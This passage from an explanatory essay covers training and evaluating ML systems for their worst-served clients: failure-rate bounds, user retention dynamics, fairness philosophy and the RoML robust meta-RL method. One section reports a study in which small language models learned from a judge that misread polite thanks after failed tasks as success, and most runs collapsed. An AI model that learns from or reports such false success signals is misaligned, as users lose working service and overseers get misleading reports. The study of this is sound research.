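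If a share $p$ of clients fare badly, the chance of picking $n$ clients at random and finding no such client is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds once $n$ is reasonably large. An operator needs 29 clients without a failure to rule out a failing share of 10%, about 300 to rule out 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. A single failure among 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

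With two clients the limit is 78%, so the two successful cooling trials, taken purely as a count, can't rule out a controller that does badly at three plants out of four. Engineers have other reasons to think it would do better than that. Longer trials at the same two plants wouldn't lower the limit.

The formula also assumes that the clients are a random sample of those the system will serve, but pilot sites tend to be willing, well staffed and well equipped with sensors. Ten plants with the same owner and chillers also provide much less evidence than ten unrelated plants, since they would probably all fail for the same reason.

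An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more clients and using more runs for each. A budget of 6,000 runs covers 300 clients with 20 runs each, or 60 clients with 100 each. The first option can lower the upper limit on the share of clients the system fails outright to 1%, and the second only to about 5%. But the second gives much better estimates of how each client fares. The first seems better for detecting harms that are obvious when they happen, and the second for detecting a modest but persistent loss of quality.

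Medical researchers often have too few patients in a group and too few of the medical events their models predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2021) reports that these shortages made its estimates imprecise and may have left too little data to detect differences. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes adding synthetic test cases for small groups. In its experiments, the largest errors in the estimates were smaller than with real test data alone. I would be wary of relying on this for very small groups, because a generator trained on a few patients can only produce variations of those patients.

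### Clients who left

Records also leave out clients who gave up. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients are badly served and half of those cancel before the operator measures anything. The badly served then make up 50 of the remaining 950 clients, or 5.3% instead of 10%, although the system hasn't improved. To avoid this, an operator can list every client at the start and count everyone on the list, including those who leave early.

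Estimating accuracy reliably for each client takes many runs per client, but requiring many runs excludes clients with few records. Koh and colleagues kept only Amazon reviewers with at least 150 usable reviews, which made their estimate of the model's accuracy for each reviewer fairly reliable. Their 10th-percentile accuracy therefore describes frequent reviewers, and the model may do better or worse for people who wrote only a few reviews.

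### Users who say thank you for a failure

Operators who can't observe whether a run succeeded often go by what the user says next. But when a run fails, people tend to politely thank the system for trying and then leave, and a program that counts the thanks as approval records the failure as a success.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a system also learns from such readings. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate small model that read the user's request, next move and words, but never saw the result. The simulated users sometimes thanked the model clearly and sometimes complained, replied vaguely or politely gave up. The model regularly took an exam on 50 other shopping tasks,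 scored from 0 to 100.

Kongsilp ran this version five times for 14 days. Models in these experiments started at around 13. Two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for models that learned from true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had learned that night from one to three failed attempts that ended in warm thanks. In one of these attempts, the model bought nothing, the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave this reaction the top score.

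The five runs averaged 22.5, but none was close to that. If each run had been a different customer's device, two customers would have had a useful assistant and three a useless one.

The judge had seemed accurate in an earlier test on other conversations, where it labelled only 2.9% of negative reactions as positive. That error rate is too high when nearly every attempt fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of 30 attempts succeed, and the judge labels one of those three and 3% of the 27 failures as successes. It then accepts one good lesson and, on average, 0.8 bad ones. The judge also did much worse on the reactions that mattered most, labelling 15.8% of the recorded give-ups and polite complaints from these runs as success.

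Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. This cut the 15.8% to 1.0%, though the judge also detected fewer real acceptances. Four of five new runs stood at 53 to 60 after two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single case in which the user politely gave up. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, and Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

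A better judge can't help when users don't know what happened. Kongsilp also tried the improved judge on simulated customer service, where customers can't see the database that shows whether the agent did what they asked. About 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. After learning from the judge's verdicts, the larger of two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of its exam tasks to 4%. It also fell when it learned from true outcomes, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

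There are other reasons not to read too much into these results. The models were tiny and all the users were simulated. In the shop, the model learned little besides how to complete a purchase, so a "collapse" mostly meant that it stopped buying. The guide used to label the improved judge's training data contained an example nearly identical to the failure the judge was meant to fix. The experiment shows how a few misread reactions can ruin a system that learns unattended, but we can't use the three-in-five figure to estimate how often this would happen with real customers.

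User feedback can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The automated check behind these figures agreed well with human annotators on artificial conversations but only weakly on real ones. The two papers are compatible because Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback, which may only be politeness, and used only corrections, requests for clarification and complaints, which usually point to a real problem.

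Using a language model as the judge instead of users brings back the difficulty in another form. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. On the real conversations, a strong judge model preferred that revision 34% of the time when the large model wrote it and 54% of the time when the small model did.

A less demanding safeguard is to check a random sample of apparently satisfied users against what actually happened. Before any training in the customer-service test, Kongsilp compared the judge's classifications of 292 conversations with the database. Of the 34 customers the judge had classified as satisfied, 20 had not got what they asked for.

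## Why optimise for the worst-off share: reliability, departing users and adoption

An operator that knows how its worst-served clients fare still needs a reason to improve their results, because doing so often makes results worse for the other clients. The practical reasons are that a new client can't know in advance whether the system will serve it badly, that badly served users leave, and that reports of failure put off new buyers. The moral reason, which holds even if nobody leaves or complains, is that the worst off have the strongest claim to help.

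### A buyer gets one result

Greenberg and colleagues argue that training for the average limits reliability, because nobody knows beforehand which task the system will face. In the ten-client example, a new buyer under policy A has a 90% chance of getting 10 and a 10% chance of getting −20. Under policy B, it is certain to get 6. The buyer can't offset one loss with nine gains, as the landlord with ten plants can.

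That alone doesn't make B the better purchase. The expected result under A is 7, and a buyer who cares only about the expected result should take the gamble, even if it can take it only once. The argument needs a further premise, which is that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Suppose each unit lost counts λ times as much as a unit gained. Policy A is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20\lambda = 9 - 2\lambda$$

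which is below 6 once λ exceeds 1.5. For a hospital that has to keep its operating theatres cool, λ could be far higher than that. For a large firm that would pay slightly more for electricity, it is probably close to 1.

Ordinary commercial arrangements can also weaken the argument. If the tenth client notices the problem within a month and cancels, its average over the year is −20/12, or about −1.7, instead of −20. The seller can also offer insurance, because it can average over all ten clients and a single buyer can't. If it collected 3 from each of the nine well-served clients and paid the 27 to the tenth, every client would end up with 7, which is better than B.

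Such a guarantee works for energy bills, where the loss is measurable and money makes up for it, but it does little for a person a chatbot has encouraged to start drinking again. The reliability argument is therefore strongest for serious harms that money can't repair.

### How a badly served group shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a company that keeps retraining its system on data from the users who stay. In each round, the number of users in group $k$ changes as follows:

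$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the group's current size (unrelated to the λ above), $\mathcal{R}_k$ is its average loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new users who join each round. The function ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. If the loss stays constant, the group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals, which is $b_k/(1-\nu)$.

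Suppose nine majority users and one minority user join each round, and 95% of majority users stay from one round to the next but only 60% of minority users do. The majority settles at 9/0.05 = 180 users and the minority at 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the minority makes up 10% of arrivals but only about 1.4% of users. If both groups had started with 95% retention, the minority would have settled at 20 users. Most of its decline from 20 to 2.5 would then happen within five rounds of its retention falling to 60%.

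Retraining then makes this worse, because training for the average weights each group by its share of the data. In the earlier example of a single number θ that has to serve everyone, θ would move from 0.1 to 0.014 and the minority's loss would rise from 0.81 to 0.97. More of the minority would leave, and the next version of the system would give those who remain even less weight. New arrivals keep the group from disappearing. But the operator's average improves as the group shrinks, so the operator may think the system is getting better.

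Whether this gives a company a commercial reason to help the minority depends on how the majority reacts. Raising the minority's retention to 95% would add 17.5 users, for a total of 200. But if the same change cut the majority's retention from 95% to 94.4%, the majority would shrink from 180 users to about 161, and the company would have slightly fewer users than before. When retention is high, small changes in it have large effects on the number of users. A company that cares only about its number of users should help the minority if doing so barely affects the majority's retention, and otherwise may do better by letting the minority leave.

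### When equal groups drift apart

A group doesn't have to start small to end up badly served. Hashimoto and colleagues studied *fixed points*, which are mixes of users that stay the same from one round to the next. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out. For $K$ groups of equal size and equal loss, and a suitably curved (strongly convex) loss function, they prove that the fixed point under average training is unstable whenever

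$$\rho > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(\mathcal{R}))}{-\nu'(\mathcal{R})}$$

ρ measures how strongly the groups' losses respond to a small change in the mix of training data. The right-hand side is small when a slightly higher loss makes many more users leave, because the slope of the retention function, $\nu'$, is then steep. It is larger when many users leave each round regardless of loss, because newcomers then keep restoring the original mix.

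Their example has two equal groups, one best served by θ = −1 and the other by θ = 1. With squared error, θ = 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. If retention is $e^{-\mathcal{R}}$, about 37% of users stay each round. Then ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the equal split is unstable.

To see the drift, suppose chance makes the first group 1% larger than normal and the second 1% smaller. Retraining moves θ by 0.01 towards the larger group, whose loss falls from 1 to 0.98 and whose retention rises by about 2% of its normal level. With 1% more users and 2% higher retention, the group keeps about 3% more users than normal. Retained users make up 37% of the group and the rest are newcomers, whose number hasn't changed, so the group is now about 1.1% larger than normal. The imbalance has grown by a tenth in one round. If this continues, the system ends up fitting only one group, although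 neither was a minority at the start.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust training, with enough reweighting allowed to cover the smallest group they want to protect. They also prove a condition under which a group's share of users stays above a chosen floor. The group must start above the floor, both among current users and among arrivals. After some rearrangement, the rest of the condition is

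$$\text{leaving rate of the group} \;\le\; (1-\nu_{\max}) \times \frac{\text{its share of arrivals}}{\text{the floor}}$$

where $\nu_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the retention of every group. In the worked case, with a limit of 95% and a floor of 5%, a minority that makes up 10% of arrivals can lose at most 10% of its members per round. It was losing 40%.

The theorem applies only if the group's loss is low enough. Robust training lowers an upper bound on that loss, but it can't guarantee that the loss will be low enough, for instance when no single system could serve both groups well. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

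### Simulated classifiers and a real keyboard

They first tested the method on simulated data. Two groups each gained 1,000 users per round, and one simple rule could classify both accurately, but the best rule for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. With average training, the two groups began with similar accuracy, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With robust training, the worse-off group's accuracy stayed around 80%, and it was still 75% when that group made up only 1% of the data.

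The second test used real people and an autocomplete keyboard. The researchers trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five proportions. For each proportion they trained one model for the average and one robustly. A thousand workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with one of the ten keyboards. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

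The researchers fed these answers into the retention model. With average training, the minority dialect had a median satisfaction of 3.7 and a retention of 0.7. Robust training raised these figures to 4.0 and 0.85, and slightly lowered both for the majority dialect. If retention stayed at 0.7, a group would settle at 3.3 times the number of users who join it each round. At 0.85, it would settle at 6.7 times that number, or twice as many users.

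This is decent evidence that a better keyboard makes people say they would stay, but much weaker evidence that they would actually do so. No one actually left during the experiment, and the departures over time come from the simulation. The workers were also copying other people's tweets, so a worker given tweets in African-American English may never write in it themselves. With 50 people for each combination of keyboard and dialect, a retention figure of 0.7 for one group has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

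Average loss seems to have been a poor guide to what users wanted. Judging by the workers' comments, people preferred a keyboard that could complete slang to one that was good at common words, which they can type quickly anyway.

### What puts new clients off

Greenberg and colleagues support the third practical reason, adoption, only with the illustration that poor reports from 10% of clients may deter others. The closest experimental evidence is about people who watch an algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. In four of them, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the model's past forecasts, the human's, both or neither.

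The model was better in every experiment, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. The largest experiment had 1,036 participants, who ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model was wrong by about 4 places on average and the people by about 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.75 among people who had seen no forecasts and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger mistakes had no significant effect on participants' confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

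Random assignment makes this a causal result, at least for small bets on a simple forecasting model. The largest experiment was a direct replication, which Dietvorst and colleagues ran because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) also found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A company could therefore win over reluctant buyers by adding a few settings, without helping its worst-served clients.

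The experiments support the adoption argument less than they first appear to. The participants saw ordinary errors themselves, while Greenberg and colleagues are concerned with people who hear about errors that happened to others. If people drop a system after seeing it fail once, a company would lose the fewest customers by concentrating its failures on a few clients. Under policy A, nine clients in ten never see a bad run. Under policy C, which spreads the same number of bad runs at random, about 79% of clients see at least one in their first 15 runs. Policy C is better for the worst-off client but might lose more customers.

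Word of mouth changes this calculation. Suppose a buyer asks ten existing clients, chosen at random, how the system has worked for them. If one client in ten is badly served, there is a 65% chance that the buyer hears at least one bad report. If one in a hundred is, the chance is about 10%. Buyers will therefore seldom hear about harm to a small minority of clients, especially if the seller picks whom they may call. To test whether the concentration of complaints affects sales, researchers could show two groups of buyers the same average result, with complaints concentrated on a few clients for one group and spread among all clients for the other, and compare how many in each group buy.

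News coverage can make even a very rare failure matter. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. But the department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so we can't tell from this case what consequences the crash alone would have had. Passengers might have kept riding if the regulator hadn't intervened.

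### People whom commercial pressure doesn't protect

The retention and adoption arguments both depend on badly served clients noticing the problem and acting on it. The gameable users in the chatbot simulations do neither, because they like the replies that harm them. In the retention model, their share of users therefore grows instead of shrinking. If they make up 2% of arrivals, and 98% of them stay each round compared with 95% of everyone else, they settle at about 4.9% of all users. A company that retrains on feedback from the users it keeps would then give gameable users' reactions more than twice the weight of their share of arrivals.

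Other people notice the harm but can't leave. Tenants don't choose their building's cooling controller, and employees use the chatbot their firm bought. Children boarding a school bus aren't customers of the driverless taxi that passes it. A company that improves its worst results only to keep customers has no reason to count any of these people. To protect them, someone has to measure harm directly and have a motive other than sales.

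### The average and the worst off

The political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in society. He concluded that inequalities should work to the advantage of the worst-off group. He also thought this arrangement would be stable, because minorities would consent to it and try to maintain it. Hashimoto and colleagues present their work as applying this idea to the distribution of accuracy.

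The economist John Harsanyi started from the same ignorance and reached a different conclusion. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the rules with the highest average welfare, because that average is their expected welfare. The buyer of a cooling controller is in almost exactly this position. If the client values measure welfare, the buyer should prefer policy A. The −20 would then already include how bad the outcome is for the tenth client, so objecting that it is especially bad counts the same harm twice.

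Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, shows how close the two positions are by turning them into a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent then decides which inhabitant the designer will be. If the opponent can choose anybody, it chooses the worst off, so the designer should raise the minimum. If it must give everyone an equal chance, the designer should raise the average. Cousins also studies cases in between, where the opponent can choose only from a limited set of lotteries. If the opponent can make any person at most 1/α times as likely as under an equal lottery, the designer should maximise CVaR, by the reweighting argument given earlier.

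The pure worst-case rule can require enormous sacrifices for tiny gains. Suppose 999 of 1,000 clients get 10 and one gets 0, and a new policy would raise that one client to 1 but cut everyone else to 5. The worst-case rule favours the change, although the others lose 4,995 in total and the one client gains 1. I can't see a good argument for doing that. CVaR favours the change only when α is below 0.12%, so even an α of 1% rules it out.

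Optimising for the average is the other extreme, and it can be just as unreasonable when the badly served clients are very rare, as the break-even formula at the start illustrates.

Specifying what the values measure resolves part of the dispute. Hashimoto and colleagues cite Harsanyi for the view that diminishing returns are an alternative to Rawls's rule. If the values are savings in dollars, a follower of Harsanyi would convert them into welfare before averaging, because a dollar usually matters more to a client who is losing money. This already favours the worse off to some extent.

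The remaining disagreement is a moral one about whether a gain to nine people can make up for a loss to a tenth person. *Prioritarians* take a middle position and give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A simple version scores a policy by a weighted average of the mean and the minimum. In the ten-client example, policy B scores higher once the minimum has more than 1/27 (about 3.7%) of the weight, so a person could agree with Harsanyi almost entirely and still choose B.

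### Does helping the worst off mean dragging others down?

A common objection to equality is that one can achieve it by making the better off worse off, which benefits nobody. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for making machine learning fair do this.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A developer can first have it flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by having the system flag fewer white patients. This second change makes the two groups' detection rates equal, but the system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

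Developers rarely intend this. They typically ask for the highest accuracy possible with equal rates between groups. Changing the system's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the way to equalise the rates with the least loss of accuracy is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite work on computer vision in which most of the methods tested reduced the average detection rate for every group. Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides such losses.

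Some defenders of equality think levelling down improves things in one respect but reject it overall because they also value welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues think it can be justified if it serves a further purpose. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the matter, and supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as helping their cause. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed its swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them. Making a cancer screening system miss more tumours serves no comparable purpose.

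The objection is much weaker against CVaR and the worst-case rule, because neither score can rise when a client's value falls. An objective that measured only the gap between clients would rate a system that gave everyone −20 as highly as policy B, whereas CVaR would score that system at −20. Compared with policy A, B gives nine clients 4 less each and the tenth 26 more. Mittelstadt and colleagues would allow losses to one group only if they are necessary to benefit another, and B meets that condition if no other policy can help the tenth client with smaller losses to the other nine.

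Tail objectives can still permit waste because they ignore gains above the tail, but adding a small weight on the mean fixes this. Rules described as Rawlsian can also permit waste if they require the worst-off members of each group to fare *equally* badly. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a developer could meet such a requirement by making those people worse off.

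*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines a requirement that groups fare equally well with a separate baseline for each group, based on how it would do without any fairness rule. This combination makes levelling down impossible, but it is very strict. With policy A as the baseline, it rules out policy B, since nine clients would fall below 10. It would permit an improvement for the tenth client only if the other nine lost nothing. Exact equality is also hard to achieve. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers clients that jointly train a model without pooling their data, and calls identical results for all of them infeasible because machine learning is probabilistic.

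Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as a lowest acceptable detection rate for every group. On a standard dataset, raising the minimum increased the disadvantaged group's selection rate until it matched the other group's, after which both rose together. The other group's rate never had to fall. Overall accuracy was lower than equality constraints would give for the same gap, and the researchers showed these results only for the data they had used to fit the system. Minimum rates also help only if it is possible to select more people. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down caused by a fairness method from levelling down caused by limited resources. A clinic with 100 scanning appointments can't offer more of them to one group without offering fewer to another.

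### Choosing α

These positions have different implications for the robustness level.

| Reason for the objective | What it implies for α |
|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 1, with values converted to welfare first |
| Priority to the worst-off group | The share of the smallest group that counts |
| Priority to the worst-off individual | Close to 0 |
| Extra weight for the worse off, some for everyone | Several levels combined, including 1 |
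| A minimum that everyone is owed | No α; count the clients below the minimum |
| Equality for its own sake | No α; CVaR doesn't measure gaps |
| Keeping a minority from leaving | At most its share of arrivals |

The reliability argument doesn't set a single α, because it depends on the buyer's attitude to losses. In the ten-client example, a buyer is indifferent between A and B when losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, and CVaR rates the two equally at α = 0.75. A buyer who is more afraid of losses should use a smaller α, but the exact match between loss weight and α would change with other numbers. For adoption, a rough guide is to set α to one divided by the number of clients a typical buyer hears from. If buyers hear from about ten clients, an α near 0.1 covers the minorities they are likely to hear about.

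Choosing α based on the size of the smallest group that counts is the easiest rule to explain, but someone must decide which groups count. The rule may also protect the wrong people. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the cases with the highest losses may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

An operator that sets α from its current users may also set it too late. In the worked case, the minority has fallen from 10% of arrivals to 1.4% of users. CVaR at α = 0.1 multiplies each user's weight by at most 10, so the minority can now have at most 14% of the training weight, whereas it could have had all of it before its members left. The operator should therefore estimate the group's share from sign-ups, though even these will understate it if bad reports have already kept some people away.

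## Reinforcement learning that trains on the hardest tasks

The most direct way to train for the worst-off share is to run the system on a batch of N tasks, keep the αN with the lowest returns, and learn only from those. With 100 simulated cooling plants and α = 0.05, a developer would run the current controller on all 100, adjust it using only the five plants where it did worst, and draw a new batch. Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025) use this method in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* to train models that predict the behaviour of physical systems.

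In reinforcement learning, training only on the tail of worst results discards most of the runs collected. It can also push the policy in the wrong direction if the tail consists of the worst runs of a single task. Greenberg and colleagues proved that this second problem disappears when the tail consists of the hardest tasks, and they built an algorithm called RoML (Robust Meta RL) that avoids discarding data.

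### How the wrong baseline misdirects training

*Policy gradient* methods improve a policy by making the actions in good runs more likely and the actions in bad runs less likely. For each run $i$ they compute

$$(R_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{actions in run } i)$$

and move the policy's parameters θ along the average of these terms. The part after the bracket is the change in θ that makes the run's actions more likely. The number $b$, called the *baseline*, sets what counts as a good run. If all returns lie between 990 and 1,010, a baseline of 0 makes every run look about equally good, and chance drowns out the differences that matter. A baseline near 1,000 brings them out.

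With the average objective, any fixed baseline $b$ gives the right direction on average. The probabilities of all possible returns always sum to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total, and the contributions of $b$ cancel. Because the baseline can be chosen freely, most advanced methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from the current situation, and use its prediction as the baseline.

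The freedom is lost when the objective is CVaR over runs. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor showed in 2015 that the gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q} (x - q)\,\nabla_\theta P(x)\,dx$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability density of a return $x$ and $q$ is the α-quantile. Only the quantile itself works as a baseline, and another one can even reverse the direction.

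In a made-up example of 100 drives on one road, two end in crashes and score −20 each, six have minor faults and score −1 each, twelve score 0, and the other 80 score 13 each. The mean is about 10. With α = 0.1, the tail is the ten worst drives, which average −4.6, and the quantile is 0.

Suppose a small change to the policy would turn three of the faulty drives into one crash and two good drives. The ten worst drives would then be three at −20, three at −1 and four at 0, averaging −6.3. CVaR would fall, so the learner should avoid the change.

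To evaluate the change, the learner subtracts the baseline from each score in the tail, multiplies the result by the change in how often that score occurs, and adds the products. With the quantile as the baseline, it gets (−20)(+1) + (−1)(−3) = −17, which is correct because −17 spread over ten drives is the fall of 1.7. With the mean of 10 as the baseline, it gets (−30)(+1) + (−11)(−3) = +3, so it adopts the change.

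The tail always contains ten drives, so when two leave it, the next two worst take their place. The calculation with the wrong baseline doesn't account for this. Its high baseline makes every drive in the tail count as very bad, so the learner gets credit for having fewer of them, even though the number can't change.

According to Greenberg and colleagues, developers who wanted CVaR over runs therefore had to either use REINFORCE, a basic method with no critic, and accept very noisy learning, or keep the critic and accept a biased direction. In both cases, the learner can learn what to avoid but gets no examples of what works, because all the successful runs lie outside the tail.

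Discarding all but a share α of the runs also increases the variance of the learner's estimated direction by a factor of about 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05.

### Why the bias disappears when the tail consists of tasks

When the tail consists of tasks, the learner ranks tasks by their average return and uses every run from the worst-served ones, including the good runs. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the gradient is then

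$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(V) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\text{tail}} D(z) \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} (x - b)\,\nabla_\theta P_z(x)\,dx\,dz$$

for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on θ. Here $D(z)$ is how often task $z$ occurs and $P_z(x)$ is the density of returns in that task. The inner integral covers all returns and not only those below a quantile, so the probabilities in it sum to 1 and the baseline cancels, as it does with the average objective.

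The tail can still change as the policy improves, because some tasks leave it and others enter. The proof has to show that this doesn't add a further term, and it does so with two facts. A policy can change how well it drives in the rain, but it can't change how often it rains. The tasks in the tail must always have a total probability of α, so the tasks that enter have the same total probability as the tasks that leave. And for a very small change in the policy, only tasks at the edge of the tail can cross it, all of which have a value equal to the quantile. The swap therefore exchanges tasks of equal value and equal probability, which leaves CVaR unchanged. (The formal version uses the Reynolds transport theorem, better known from fluid dynamics.)

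In the driving example, suppose that the road is one of many and belongs to the worst-served 10%. The learner now counts all 100 drives, so the proposed change scores

$$(-20)(+1) + (-1)(-3) + (13)(+2) - b\,(1 - 3 + 2) = 9$$

whatever the baseline is. The positive result is correct, because the change does raise the road's average slightly, from 9.94 to 10.03. It also causes an extra crash. If a developer adds the worst drives to the objective to prevent that, the old problem with the baseline returns.

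The theorem assumes that returns vary continuously and that similar tasks have similar values. It also requires each task's true average, which in practice the learner has to estimate from a few runs. Greenberg and colleagues used only one run of two to four episodes per task in their experiments with the direct method. The learner then selects tasks partly by luck, much as it would if it selected the worst runs, so some of the bias presumably comes back.

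Even with perfect estimates, the theorem covers only the direction of learning, and the direct method is still as noisy as before. If the learner could draw tasks only from the tail, it could use every run. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this would reduce the variance by at least a factor of α, which cancels the penalty for discarding runs. But the learner doesn't know which tasks are in the tail, and that set changes as the policy improves.

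### RoML step by step

RoML learns where the hard tasks are while it trains. It needs a description of each task in numbers, such as the weight of a robot or the amount of rain, and a family of probability distributions over those numbers that it can adjust. It starts from the real distribution of tasks and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the adjustable distribution, with a fixed share (20% in most of the experiments) from the real one so that ordinary tasks never vanish from training.
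2. Run the policy on every task and train on all the runs, using any existing meta-learning algorithm.
3. Give each task a weight equal to its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the adjusted one. These *importance weights* correct for having drawn hard tasks too often.
4. Use the weights to estimate the α-quantile of returns under the real distribution.
5. Find the return that separates the worst 20% of the current batch from the rest, and take whichever is higher, this or the estimated α-quantile, as the cut-off.
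6. Refit the adjustable distribution to the tasks at or below the cut-off, counting each by its weight.

The procedure for moving the distribution is the *cross-entropy method*, an established technique for simulating rare events. The 20% in step 5 keeps the refit from depending on a handful of tasks. In a batch of 40 tasks with α = 0.05, only two would fall in the tail at first, too few to show where the hard tasks lie.

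Suppose tasks differ only in rainfall, returns fall as the rain gets heavier, and rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The worst 5% of tasks then have rainfall above 3.0, with an average of 4.0. In the first batch, the worst 20% have rainfall above 1.6 and an average of 2.6, so RoML moves the mean of its distribution to 2.6. About 32% of the next batch lies above 3.0. This is more than 20%, so RoML now uses 3.0 as the cut-off. It then weights the tasks above the cut-off and refits the distribution, which gives a mean of 4.0. The mean stays there as long as the same tasks remain the hardest.

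Without the weights, the mean would rise to 5.6, then 8.6, and keep rising, and the policy would end up training for storms that hardly ever occur. Together, the weights and the cut-off in step 5 make RoML target a chosen α instead of the single worst task.

In this example, about 47% of each batch comes from the real worst 5% of tasks, compared with 5% under ordinary sampling. The other tasks are milder, because an exponential distribution always includes values below 3.0. RoML therefore trains on an approximation of the tail. The milder tasks may help, since the policy also has to work in them.

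RoML also trains on every run, whatever its result, so a lucky run can't remove a task from the current training update. Luck can still skew the refit, but this affects only which tasks are chosen next.

### The bridge in the rain

Greenberg and colleagues first tried this on a small navigation problem called Khazad Dum. An agent has to reach a target as quickly as possible. It can take a short path across an uncovered bridge over an abyss, or a longer path that avoids the bridge. Rain makes the bridge slippery, so the agent moves less accurately, and it also directly lowers the agent's score. An agent that falls can no longer reach the target and loses points for every remaining step.

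The tasks differ only in how hard it is raining. The agent isn't told how hard, and the rain has an effect only on the bridge, so the agent has to step onto the bridge to find out. It has four attempts in the same weather.

With the average objective, the agent learned to try the bridge and occasionally fell. With α = 0.01, both the direct method and RoML learned to take the long path. That path took a few extra steps in every kind of weather but gave much better results in the worst 1%. RoML learned considerably faster than the direct method, and its average return was competitive with that of ordinary training.

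The sampler also adjusted appropriately, drawing heavier rain during the first half of training. Once the agent had settled on the long path, rain no longer affected its return, so no task was harder than another and the distribution gradually moved back to normal weather.

This case is about as favourable as one could design, because a single safe choice removes the whole risk with little loss. In cooling or driving, a policy would more often have to do slightly worse in common conditions to do better in rare ones.

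### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The robots were a two-legged "half-cheetah" that learns to run, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Some versions varied the target speed or location across tasks, others varied the robot's mass, and others varied its mass, head size and damping. Masses ranged from half to double the normal value. Three further versions varied ten physical properties at once.

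Greenberg and colleagues added RoML to two existing meta-learning algorithms, VariBAD and PEARL, without changing any of their settings. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points (*seeds*), tested it on 1,000 tasks, and set α to 0.05, so the score depended on the worst 50 tasks. They ran VariBAD in all 12 environments and PEARL in six, which gives 18 comparisons.

The paper reports that RoML raised CVaR in all 18 comparisons, but three of the gains were within the noise, smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. The smallest gain was one point, from 1,140 to 1,141. The mean return rose slightly in five comparisons and fell in the other 13.

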